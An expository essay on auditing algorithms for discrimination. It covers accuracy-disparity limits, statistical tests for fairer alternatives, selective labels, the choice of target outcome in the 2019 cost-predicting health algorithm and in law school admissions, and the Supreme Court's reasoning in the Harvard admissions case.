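Suppose a lender has 500 applicants in each of two groups, and 400 in Group 1 and 300 in Group 2 would repay. A perfectly accurate model would approve exactly those 700 people, so the selection rates would be 80% and 60%. To close the gap, the lender would have to refuse 100 people in Group 1 who would repay, approve 100 people in Group 2 who would default, or make a mix of these errors totaling 100. Each option means 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so a policy with no gap can be at most 90% accurate.

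A lender whose model is 95% accurate could truthfully say that closing the gap would reduce the model's accuracy, but one whose model is 85% accurate could not say that the gap is mathematically unavoidable.

The general result uses utility, which Laufer and colleagues define as the share of good borrowers approved minus λ times the share of defaulters approved. The number λ sets how much a bad approval hurts. A policy with no gap can reach a utility of at most:

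U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ is the number of people who would repay, n₋ is the number who would default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where Group 1 has the higher rate. In the example, with λ set to 1, the limit is 1 − (500/700) × 0.2, or about 0.86. It is 0.14 below 1 because the lender would have to refuse 100 of the 700 good borrowers.

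Laufer and colleagues found that real models usually fall well short of this limit, so the limit rarely gives a firm a good defence. But the calculation assumes someone already knows who will repay, which no real lender does. The formula also allows decisions made partly by chance. Gillis and colleagues reject such models for lending because a refused applicant could keep applying until approved.

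### Why the best alternative is hard to find

Laufer and colleagues also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy has less disparity at the same utility. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the computing time growing explosively as the problem gets larger.

Their proof uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given total. Choosing whom to approve is similar, because approving each type of applicant adds a fixed amount to the lender's utility and to the gap between groups. With 60 types of applicant, there are more than a billion billion possible policies.

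They think this rarely matters in practice, because getting close to the best policy is much easier than finding it. If a firm knows how each type of applicant is likely to behave, it can quickly find a policy whose disparity is as close to the minimum as it likes. If the law counts an alternative only when it reduces disparity by some meaningful amount, a firm that gets within that amount of the minimum is safe from a challenge. If a plaintiff finds a large improvement, the firm probably didn't search hard enough.

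The proof does not cover real firms, which have only samples of past applicants, although Laufer and colleagues point to other research that handles particular kinds of model. The audits by Gillis and colleagues also support their view. In the audit of people with thin credit files, the solver ran out of time before proving that it had found the best model, but it had already found one that cut the gap on the search data from 13.9 points to 3.3.

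### Is the improvement real or lucky?

A smaller gap on test data may still be due to chance. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, designed a statistical test for this. It starts from the assumption that nobody can improve on the current algorithm and asks whether the data contradict it:

1. Split the records at random into two parts, for example two halves.
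2. Use one part to build a candidate algorithm, with any search method.
3. Use the other part to check whether the candidate is more accurate for each of the two groups and has less disparity. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
4. Repeat this with new splits and take the median p-value. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real improvement. To claim significance at the usual 5% level, the median must be below 2.5%.

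Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital algorithm that predicted patients' medical costs instead of their health. The hospital automatically enrolled the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. Since the programme was meant for the sickest people, they measured accuracy by how many chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year. They measured disparity by the difference in this number between Black and White enrolled patients. A large difference meant that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled.

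In the first split, the hospital's algorithm enrolled Black patients with 6.33 illnesses on average and White patients with 5.14. The candidate algorithm enrolled Black patients with an average of 7.44 and White patients with 7.35, so the gap fell from 1.19 to 0.09. Over seven splits, the median p-value was 0.0001. The researchers also showed that the hospital could cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group.

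When they measured accuracy by the patients' medical costs instead, they no longer found a significant improvement. The hospital's defence therefore depends on whether its legitimate goal is to reach patients who are sick or patients whose care is expensive.

A negative result is harder to interpret because it may mean that no better algorithm exists or that the search was too weak to find it. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the best combinations of error rates that any algorithm could achieve for the two groups, then test whether the current algorithm achieves one of them. Their test therefore does not rely on a particular search. According to Auerbach and colleagues, however, this method cannot handle limits such as the hospital's fixed number of places.

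### How to cheat, and how to prevent it

A firm wants its model to look fair, and a plaintiff wants to show that a fairer one exists, so both have reasons to choose results that favor them. Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall named this problem "D-hacking" in 2024. According to Laufer and colleagues, Black, Gillis and Hall argue that a reduction in disparity on the training data may disappear on new people, so requiring firms to report such reductions invites manipulation.

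Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, all with a true gap of ten percentage points between groups. With 1,000 test applicants in each group, the measured gap will typically be off by about two points. If these errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be only about five points, and the lender could report that figure without inventing any data. The lender can correct for this by measuring the chosen model again on applicants whose data were not used to choose it.

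An analyst can also cheat by splitting the data repeatedly until one split gives the desired answer. With one split and a 5% significance level, an analyst who secretly made 20 independent attempts would find at least one false improvement 64% of the time. Auerbach and colleagues make this harder by using the median of several splits. If seven splits were independent, the chance of a false result in one attempt would be about 1 in 78,000. Real splits overlap because they come from the same records, so the protection is weaker than this. Auerbach and colleagues still prove that the median is harder to manipulate when the analyst must use enough splits.

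Plaintiffs also have the advantage of seeing what happened after the firm started using its model. Laufer and colleagues imagine a firm with two models that looked identical during development. It picks one arbitrarily, and data from later applicants show that the other would have produced less disparity. A plaintiff can present the other model as a better alternative, although the firm could not have known this when it chose. Laufer and colleagues suggest using only the data available at that time to judge whether the firm did something wrong. It makes sense to use all the data to decide which model the firm should use from now on.

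### When a court has no fresh data

By the time of a trial, the plaintiff may have seen all the available records, leaving none for a fair test. Laufer and colleagues describe an absurd rule that approves every past applicant who repaid and every new applicant. A court that tested this rule on the records the plaintiff had already seen would give it perfect scores, although it only reproduces past outcomes and doesn't separate new applicants who will repay from those who won't.

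A judge would reject that rule, but Laufer and colleagues argue that no clear line separates it from ordinary models. A nearest-neighbour model gives each applicant the outcome of the most similar person in the records. Like that rule, it gets every past case right, because each past applicant's closest match is their own record. A large enough neural network can also get every past case right.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must look beyond measured scores and judge whether it is reasonable to expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on future applicants, with significantly less disparity. This is fairly easy when both models are of the same kind, but harder when a plaintiff offers a complex neural network to replace a simple logistic regression, because complex models are more likely to memorise their training data. They offer no general method for such cases, so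 judges have considerable discretion over what counts as reasonable.

Fagan suggests that the parties avoid part of the problem by setting aside test data that neither can see until both have built their models. The data would have to resemble the firm's real applicants but could be synthetic.

### How close is equal?

Suppose a lender uses Model A and a plaintiff proposes Model B. Of 1,000 held-out loans, 55 are predicted correctly only by A and 45 only by B. The models are both right or both wrong on the other 900. A therefore predicts 10 more loans correctly, which makes it one percentage point more accurate. The standard error of this difference is √(55 + 45 − 10²/1,000)/1,000, or about one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +3, so B could be anywhere from one point more accurate than A to three points less accurate.

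The plaintiff can say there is no significant difference between the models, and the lender can say B may be three points worse. Both are right, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are equal. With only 100 loans, an auditor could hardly tell any two reasonable models apart.

More data would narrow the interval, but someone would still have to decide how large a loss of accuracy is acceptable. With 10,000 loans in the same proportions, A's lead would be between 0.4 and 1.6 points. A would clearly be more accurate, but perhaps by too little to matter. If the tolerance were two points, B would pass with 10,000 loans because the whole interval is below two. With 1,000 loans, the data would not yet show that B was close enough.

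A statistician can calculate the interval but cannot say how much accuracy a lender should give up for a smaller disparity. The lender would choose a tolerance of zero, and the plaintiff would choose a generous one. Lawmakers or a regulator should therefore set the tolerance, or a court if they have not acted, because it determines how a business and its applicants share the burden of equality. They should set it before anyone sees the results, and the lender should supply evidence of what the lost accuracy would cost.

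US law gives only partial guidance. Black and colleagues find some legal authority for accepting an alternative that is slightly less effective or costs the defendant something, but the cases are not consistent. It is also unclear how large the reduction in disparity must be. Auerbach and colleagues cite a survey of employment cases in which six federal appeals courts accepted arguments about whether a disparity was large enough to matter in practice, three rejected them and three had no clear precedent. Gillis and colleagues want regulators to say which measures of disparity to use and the law to clarify how much performance a lender must give up.

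The tolerance should also be measured in the units of the goal. If B's 55 extra mistakes were refusals of good borrowers, they would cost the lender 5,500 dollars. If A's 45 extra mistakes were loans to people who defaulted, they would cost 27,000 dollars. The lender would then earn 21,500 dollars more with B, even though B is less accurate.

### Fagan's cap on proxy power

Fagan would settle close cases with a cap on proxy power. One of his measures uses R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. If a model explains 65% of the variation in loan repayment and adding race raises this to 70%, the model's proxy power is 5%. He suggests that experience might show 5% or less to be a fair margin of error. Courts would ignore differences between models under the cap, and institutions could stop searching once they found a model under it.

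Such a rule would be easy to apply, but the measure fails when a model uses a perfect proxy for race, which is when it matters most. Suppose a city has two postcodes, each populated entirely by a different race. Model P uses income and postcode and explains 65% of the variation in repayment. Adding race leaves the figure at 65%, because postcode contains the same information. Model Q uses only income and explains 59%, and adding race raises this to 65%. Model P therefore has a proxy power of zero, while Model Q has a proxy power of 6 percentage points and exceeds the cap. The lender would have to give up Model Q, which ignores race, but could keep Model P, which uses postcode as an exact substitute for race.

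This happens because the rise in R² measures only what race would add to a model. The better a proxy reveals race, the less race can add. Fagan's bank example has the same problem, because adding marital status to a model that already contains the two proxies for it cannot raise R².

He also mentions a measure that multiplies each variable's correlation with race by its importance in the model and adds up the results. This would detect the postcode, but he warns that it can be inaccurate. His basic comparison of the model with and without the suspected proxy is more reliable. In the city with two postcodes, the model explains 65% with the postcode and 59% without it, so the lender would have to argue that the difference matters to its business.

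## Which measurable outcome should stand for the goal?

Every method for comparing models measures success by a recorded outcome, such as repayment. If that outcome is a poor stand-in for the goal, a search for the best model will select the one that does best on the wrong measure. The best-documented example is the hospital algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues tested. Its designers had specified exactly what it should predict, and it predicted that well, but the outcome they chose was a poor stand-in for the goal.

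### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had data that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

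The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

An auditor who accepted cost as the goal would have found little wrong with the algorithm, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

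The programme's purpose, however, was to help sick people, and Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

Both results hold because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. The difference is $1,801 per year between patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Whatever the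 causes, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The researchers estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm could not simply reproduce this result, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the original algorithm had made its predictions.

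A second experiment is more informative about what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data in the same way, changing only the target outcome. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores on held-out data.

| Target outcome | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
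|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its designers had trained it to find. Switching the training target from total cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share, without any fairness constraint in training.

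The manufacturer had reasons for choosing cost. The programmes aim partly to save money, insurers record costs carefully, and a Society of Actuaries comparison of ten leading algorithms also judged them by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes save money by preventing medical crises, while spending on primary care and help at home goes up. Even a hospital that only wanted to save money would have had reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs, and a model that did so selected about 50% more Black patients.

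### Is illness the right target?

A count of chronic illnesses may miss people who struggle to get care, because a doctor has to diagnose an illness before it appears in the records. The count also doesn't measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most.

*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for a measure of need:

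- It must not be the outcome the model was trained on, or depend on the data used to construct that outcome.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, not of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

When no available measure meets all three conditions, the audit is informative only under the framework, and the hospital must obtain a better measure before reaching a verdict. In the 2019 study, blood tests and blood pressure readings come closest to meeting the conditions, because the algorithm used only insurance claims.

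Standard fairness tests cannot replace this step. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can pass tests of group fairness while predicting the wrong quantity. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool that compares possible targets and picks the least biased, and tests it on 1,024 patients with the three targets in the table. Such a tool is useful when several targets represent the goal equally well. A hospital cannot use it to check whether they do, and the least biased target might have little to do with the programme.

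*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, a re-audit published in November 2026, supports the original diagnosis. It compared two models that differed only in whether they learned from cost or from illness, and found that training on illness substantially reduced the racial gap. It also converted the commercial score into a predicted number of illnesses. The average prediction was almost perfect, 1.35 against an actual 1.36, so an audit that checked only the average would have missed that the predictions were wrong in every subgroup the paper's method singled out.

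### What happened after 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which confirmed the findings by repeating the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

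According to Government Technology, two New York regulators wrote to the insurer UnitedHealth Group in October 2019, calling on the company to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not discriminatory or to stop using it.

The practice extended beyond one product. After working with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that biased algorithms were in use throughout the health care system. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many developers still presented predictions of cost as predictions of "health needs". He said it was unclear whether the product from 2019 was still on the market, according to KFF Health News' *Senators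 Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash*.

As a remedy, Obermeyer proposed that public health programmes pay only for algorithms whose developers state openly what the algorithms predict, and that the programmes test those predictions on independent data. The programmes would not need to inspect the algorithms' inputs or internal workings.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* bans discrimination through such tools in general terms and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other traits. A provider would have to identify the 2019 algorithm because it used age and sex. But the duty depends on a model's inputs, not its target, so a tool without such inputs would fall outside it even if it predicted cost and had the same racial bias. HHS (2026),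 the US health department, announced in June that a court had struck down the gender-identity provisions of the wider 2024 rule, but that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

### When nobody sees the outcome

The researchers could check the later health of every patient in their sample, whether or not the hospital had enrolled them. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it lends to, which is known as the selective labels problem. This differs from choosing a poor target, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) calls label bias, because a lender could choose the right outcome and still have no data on it for most of its applicants.

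The lender with the cut-off of 86 approved 78 people, of whom it expects 72 to repay. Suppose exactly 72 do. The challenger model would also have approved 78 people. Suppose the lender approved 60 of them too, and 57 of those 60 repaid. The lender rejected the other 18, so its records cannot show whether they would have repaid. If all 18 had repaid, the challenger would have earned 5,700 dollars, compared with the lender's 3,600. If all 18 had defaulted, it would have lost 6,900. To match the lender's profit, 15 of the 18 would have had to repay.

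An auditor might therefore compare the models only on the 78 people whose outcomes are known. This favours the existing model, because it leaves out good borrowers whom the lender turned away but the challenger would have approved. It can also hide a disparity if the lender held one group to a stricter standard, because the few members of that group it approved will repay unusually well and the records will contain none of the good borrowers it refused.

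*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) examined this problem in consumer lending, using records of which funded loans defaulted within five months. The researchers compared models built from funded loans alone with models that extrapolated to unfunded applicants, and tested both kinds on all applicants and on funded ones only. They concluded that lenders need to account for the missing outcomes when building and testing models.

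One common correction gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble those the lender refused. Suppose a lender approved one in four applicants with a certain income and credit history. The auditor counts each approved applicant in this group four times, to also represent the three the lender refused. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) uses such weights to test whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The method depends on two assumptions.

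The first assumption is that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded information would have repaid at the same rate. Statisticians call this "missing at random". It fails if, among four applicants who looked the same on paper, a loan officer approved only the one with a rich uncle willing to guarantee the loan, and didn't record the guarantee. The weighted figures would then overstate how likely the refused applicants were to repay.

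The second assumption is that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. A lender with a strict cut-off violates this assumption, because it has no borrowers with a score of 84 to count four times. The lender could fix this by approving a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off, but some of those loans would lose money.

Liu and colleagues also show what an auditor can conclude without either assumption, if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and disparity means a gap in selection rates. The auditor considers every possible set of missing outcomes. If the current algorithm could be improved under each set, the method produces a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no worse on disparity under all of them. Such a finding would be hard to dispute, but when an institution refuses most applicants, the range of possible outcomes may be too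 wide to support one, as with the 18 unknown borrowers. The researchers have not yet published an application to real data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing outcomes that exist but remain hidden from those that exist only after acceptance. For example, a rejected law school applicant may attend another school and then take the bar exam. The first school could in principle obtain the result, although it would partly reflect the other school's teaching. An applicant whom every school rejects has no bar result, so an auditor can only predict one. If those predictions underrate one group, the audit will also underrate that group.

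### Is bar passage a good goal for a law school?

Bar passage seems a better target than medical cost, because people must pass the exam to practise law in most of the United States. Bar passage is also central to the standards that the American Bar Association (ABA) uses to accredit law schools. According to *More than the Numbers* (Gharakhanian, Rodriguez and Anderson, 2023), the ABA tells schools to admit only applicants who appear capable of completing the course and being admitted to the bar. Its Standard 316, as adopted in 2019, requires at least 75% of a school's graduates who sit a bar exam to pass one within two years of graduating.

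Even this goal has more than one version. Roughly four in five candidates from accredited schools pass at the first attempt, and about nine in ten pass within two years. First-time passage matters to graduates because those who fail can lose months of income or a job offer. But a school that targets first-time passage counts someone who fails in July and passes in February as a failure, even though that person gets the same licence as someone who passed the first time.

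The choice of outcome also affects the measured disparity. In ABA figures from the early 2020s, roughly five in six White candidates passed the bar exam on their first attempt, compared with about three in five Black candidates. The gap was smaller for passing within two years. An admissions model trained on first-time results will therefore tend to rate Black applicants lower than one trained on two-year results.

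A school can also raise its pass rate without improving its teaching. Suppose 100 graduates sit the exam and 72 pass within two years. The 72% pass rate is below the ABA's threshold. If the school had persuaded five of the 28 unsuccessful graduates not to sit the exam, its rate would have been 72 out of 95, or 75.8%, which meets the standard.

The same move can nearly eliminate a measured disparity. Suppose 61 of 80 graduates from group 1 pass (76%) and 11 of 20 from group 2 (55%). If the five who stay away are all from group 2, its pass rate rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. The gap shrinks from 21 percentage points to 3, although no more people have become lawyers.

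Counting passes as a share of entrants would prevent this. The rate would be 72 out of 120, or 60%, whether or not the five sat the exam. A school could still raise the rate by admitting only people with high test scores, who would probably have passed anywhere. To judge the teaching, an auditor would have to compare its students' results with those of similar students at other schools.

### How well do test scores predict success?

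Most US law schools rely heavily on applicants' undergraduate grades and Law School Admission Test (LSAT) scores. AccessLex's *Roadmap to Enrolling Diverse Law School Classes* (2020) explains how a school can check whether these predict anything, using records from an actual school with some values altered for confidentiality. LSAT scores alone explained 12.4% of the variation in final law school grades among 152 students. LSAT scores and undergraduate grades together explained 19.4%.

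The example's analysis of bar results included 148 graduates. Law school grades and the number of courses taken in subjects on the exam predicted who passed. Once the model included these, adding LSAT scores and undergraduate grades did not improve its predictions by a statistically significant amount.

The LSAT may still be useful for predicting bar passage despite this result. If a high score helps people get good law school grades, and good grades go with passing, a model that already includes grades will attribute none of that benefit to the LSAT, much as controlling for schooling would have hidden the disparity in *Griggs*. An admissions office needs a model that uses only the information available when it decides whom to admit.

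Selective labels also make admissions tests look weaker than they are. Gharakhanian and colleagues cite a study in which LSAT scores explained only 2% of the variation in first-year grades at one law school, while researchers at the organisation that runs the test call its predictive power strong. Part of the explanation may be that schools choose students by their LSAT scores, so students at the same school have similar scores, and the small differences between them cannot explain much of the variation in grades.

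A standard correction shows how much this can matter. Suppose scores vary half as much among a school's students as among its applicants. If the scores explain 12.4% of the variation in grades among students, the correction puts the figure at about 36% for all applicants. But it assumes that the relationship between scores and grades is the same for people the school rejected, and that the school selected students by score alone. A school that admits people with low scores only when the rest of their application is outstanding breaks the second assumption.

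Passing the bar is also only a step towards being a good lawyer. *Putting the Bar Exam to the Test* (Scott, Goggin and colleagues, 2023) compared the bar results of new lawyers in Nevada with ratings of their work by supervisors, colleagues and judges, and found little relationship. This casts doubt on the idea that a higher score means a better lawyer. The study is little help in judging whether the exam keeps out incompetent lawyers, because people who fail and never get a licence cannot appear in it.

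### Can anyone measure a good lawyer?

Universities often say that their real aims, such as training good professionals, are too broad to measure. Marjorie Shultz, a law professor, and Sheldon Zedeck, a psychologist, tested this claim at the University of California, Berkeley, and published their results in *Predicting Lawyer Effectiveness* (2011).

They began by interviewing lawyers, judges, clients, academics and students about what makes a lawyer effective. From the answers, they identified 26 factors, including legal analysis, writing, listening, negotiation, diligence, honesty and the ability to see the world through other people's eyes. For each factor, they built a rating scale with examples of good, average and poor behaviour, so that different raters would mean roughly the same thing by the same number.

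More than 1,100 graduates of two California law schools then volunteered to take new tests. In one, they read descriptions of difficult situations at work and said what they would do. Another covered their past experiences, and others measured personality. The lawyers rated their own work on the 26 factors, and their colleagues and supervisors rated it too.

LSAT scores and undergraduate grades correlated weakly with only some of the factors. The test of work situations and the questionnaire about past experience correlated with most of them. These correlations were also modest, mostly below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings. Racial groups differed far less on the new tests than on the LSAT.

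The study makes it hard to maintain that nobody can measure professional effectiveness. It gives weaker support for using the new tests to choose students:

- The participants were already lawyers and had nothing to gain by exaggerating. Applicants competing for places might invent an impressive past.
- They were volunteers, and friendly colleagues may have rated them generously.
- All of them had got into law school, largely on the strength of their LSAT scores and grades. This made those two measures look weaker in the comparison than they would among all applicants.

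An auditor would also need to turn 26 ratings into a ranking, which requires weights. Governments often publish such weights in advance when they award contracts.

Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles has tried a more limited approach. Gharakhanian and colleagues, who work at the school or advise it, describe a structured interview for waitlisted applicants, based on skills that a national study identified as important for new lawyers. Trained faculty have conducted several hundred interviews. After three years, the team had initial evidence that the interview measures these skills consistently. An auditor would most need to know whether it predicts success in law school, which the team listed as future research.

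### Why past decisions make a poor target

A model trained on an institution's past decisions will reproduce any bias in them, as Kleinberg and colleagues warned in the case of hiring. An institution that cannot agree on an outcome may still be tempted to train on its decisions, because it has one for every applicant, which seems to solve the selective labels problem.

The University of Texas at Austin used such a model, called GRADE, to help sort graduate applications. According to Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*, GRADE's creators said it selected for academic merit. Critics objected that it relied on how elite an applicant's previous university was and reinforced biased past decisions. The University of Texas dropped it in 2020.

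Lee and colleagues built a similar model for a selective, engineering-focused US university, using 59,833 applications from four years. They trained it on three years of admissions decisions, then used it to rank the 15,540 applicants from the fourth year. The university wanted to use such a ranking to decide which applications its staff should read first, so the researchers focused on the top 20%.

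They then retrained the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same records. Only 9% of applicants landed in the top 20% in at least 97.5% of the models. Another 60% almost never did, and the remaining 31% made it in some models but not others. More than half of any one model's top group were therefore there partly by chance. When the researchers removed information about race, the share consistently at the top fell from 9% to 5%.

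These figures measure how much the models varied, not how often admissions officers would change their minds about the same applicants. Still, they undermine the idea that past decisions contain a clear ranking that a model can recover. The university admitted only about one applicant in 20, and many of those it rejected may have been as strong as those it admitted.

A model trained on past decisions also carries forward the policies behind them. The university had considered race when making the decisions in the training data. When the model included race, underrepresented minorities made up 53% of its top group, close to their 51% share of the students the university had admitted. Their share of the top group fell to 20% when race was removed. Lee and colleagues note that training a model on such decisions could arguably violate the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling, because the model would continue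 the policy the Court struck down.

The comparison also shows why an auditor needs an independent outcome. The researchers measured academic merit partly by the share of the top group that the university had admitted or waitlisted. This share was 47% with race and 49% without it, but it only measures agreement with the university. Their other measure, test scores, was more independent and also hardly changed. The average rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, a difference of about ten points on the SAT, a college admissions test. Neither measure shows whether the students did well at university, and the researchers acknowledge that training on past decisions meant accepting them as correct.

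### Does a measured target crowd out everything else?

The pass rate rises when weak graduates stay at home, which illustrates a general objection to explicit goals. People judged by a number try to improve that number and neglect whatever it leaves out. Economists often call this Goodhart's law.

Law school admissions offer some evidence for this. Gharakhanian and colleagues blame the reliance on LSAT scores mainly on the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, which factor in those scores. In a survey of admissions deans, 70% were unhappy that the rankings existed, yet a majority acknowledged that they had a major influence on admissions. Even the LSAT's maker warns schools not to rely on the test too heavily. The deans followed the scores because their schools' reputations depended on them, not because they mistook the scores for the goal.

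An audit can create the same pressure. If a school can defend a disparity by showing that its model produces more bar passes, it has a reason to care about bar passes above all else, and perhaps to drop the clinic that trains students to deal with clients.

Leaving unmeasured goals to human judgement does not necessarily serve them better. In the 2019 health care study, doctors made most of the final decisions about enrolment and could see much more about their patients than the algorithm's score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores would have made the figure 18.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%. Practical obstacles also affected who enrolled, so the doctors are not responsible for the whole shortfall. But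 their discretion did little to correct for a poor target, and a better target would have raised the share of Black patients much more.

Using several outcomes can limit the damage, as the manufacturer did when it combined health with cost. A law school could report bar passage, employment and clients' ratings of its graduates, which would make it harder to improve one by worsening the others. The school would also have to state how much each outcome matters, or it could again cite whichever one suits its model.

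Another safeguard is to keep some outcomes out of the target and use them only as a check. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem with cost by comparing the algorithm's scores with illnesses and blood tests it was never meant to predict. If a law school's pass rate rises while supervisors' ratings of its graduates fall, the school should reconsider its target. These checks have to be regular, because people adapt to a measure once it matters. An institution could also change its target to escape an unwelcome audit, so it should decide in advance when to review the target and which outcomes to check.

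Better measures take more work, and many institutions have not done even basic checks. AccessLex cites a 2016 survey in which 49% of undergraduate institutions had never studied whether the factors they used to choose between applicants predicted how well students would do.

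## Why did the US Supreme Court find Harvard's goals too vague to review?

Harvard College and the University of North Carolina (UNC) used to consider applicants' race when choosing students, saying that a diverse class served their educational aims. Students for Fair Admissions, a group that opposes racial preferences, sued both universities in 2014. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the group in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), by six votes to two against Harvard and six to three against UNC. One reason was that courts could not tell whether the universities were achieving their aims.

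The Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution lets public bodies classify people by race only if they pass a test called strict scrutiny. They need a compelling interest, and their use of race must be necessary to serve it. Harvard is private, but it had to pass the same test because it takes federal money. Like a fairness auditor, a judge applying strict scrutiny has to ask whether another policy would achieve the same goal, and therefore has to know what the goal is.

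### What the universities wanted

Harvard said diversity would help it train future leaders, prepare graduates for a more pluralistic society, educate its students better and produce new knowledge from diverse outlooks. UNC's aims included a robust exchange of ideas, innovation, engaged and productive citizens, and more empathy and understanding between races. Fagan attributes some of UNC's aims to Harvard because he takes his list from the Court's official summary, which merges the two universities' aims.

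Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion, called these goals commendable but not coherent enough for strict scrutiny. He asked how a court could know whether Harvard had trained its leaders adequately, or whether UNC's exchange of ideas was robust. He argued that even if these things could be measured, a court couldn't tell when a university had enough of them to stop using race. He said a court also couldn't work out how many fewer leaders Harvard would produce without racial preferences.

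These are separate objections, because a judge can compare two admissions policies without knowing how much success is enough. The judge needs only a measure of success and an estimate of how each policy would score on it. A lender, for example, can rank two models by profit even though no amount of profit would make it stop lending. An objective function doesn't include a stopping point, which Roberts also wanted because earlier rulings had allowed racial preferences only temporarily.

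Chief Justice Roberts contrasted the universities' aims with three that courts can assess. A judge can ask whether temporarily segregating prisoners will prevent harm, whether a remedy fully compensates victims of job discrimination, and whether a school desegregation plan produces the mix of students that would have existed without the violation. The last two have a natural stopping point, but the prison example doesn't, because someone still has to decide how much less violence would justify segregation.

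According to the text of the ruling on FindLaw, Harvard's application readers scored each applicant from 1 to 6 in several categories, including a "personal" category that covered leadership and qualities such as maturity, kindness and courage. But Roberts found no way to tell how the racial mix of a class affected what its graduates went on to do.

### The other grounds for the ruling

Roberts also objected that the universities' racial categories didn't fit their aims. Both universities counted all Asian students together, so they could not tell a class of East Asian students from a mixture of East and South Asian students. UNC's lawyer didn't know how the university classified applicants from the Middle East. A university that tracked only its percentage of Hispanic students would prefer a class with 15% from Mexico over a class with 10% from several Latin American countries, even though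 the second might offer more varied outlooks. Fagan compares this to a sports league that claims to make play safer but has no category for recording concussions.

Better data might have answered that criticism, but not the rest of Roberts' case:

- Race counted against some applicants. Places are limited, so a preference for one applicant comes at another's expense. A lower court had found that Harvard's use of race reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1%.
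- The universities relied on stereotypes. In Roberts' view, they assumed that students would bring something distinctive to the class simply because of their race.
- Neither university had an end point that Roberts would accept. They had set no date, but proposed to stop using race once their classes would be meaningfully diverse without it, or once students would get the educational benefits of diversity without it. Roberts considered the first condition a form of racial balancing and saw no way for a court to tell when a university had met the second.

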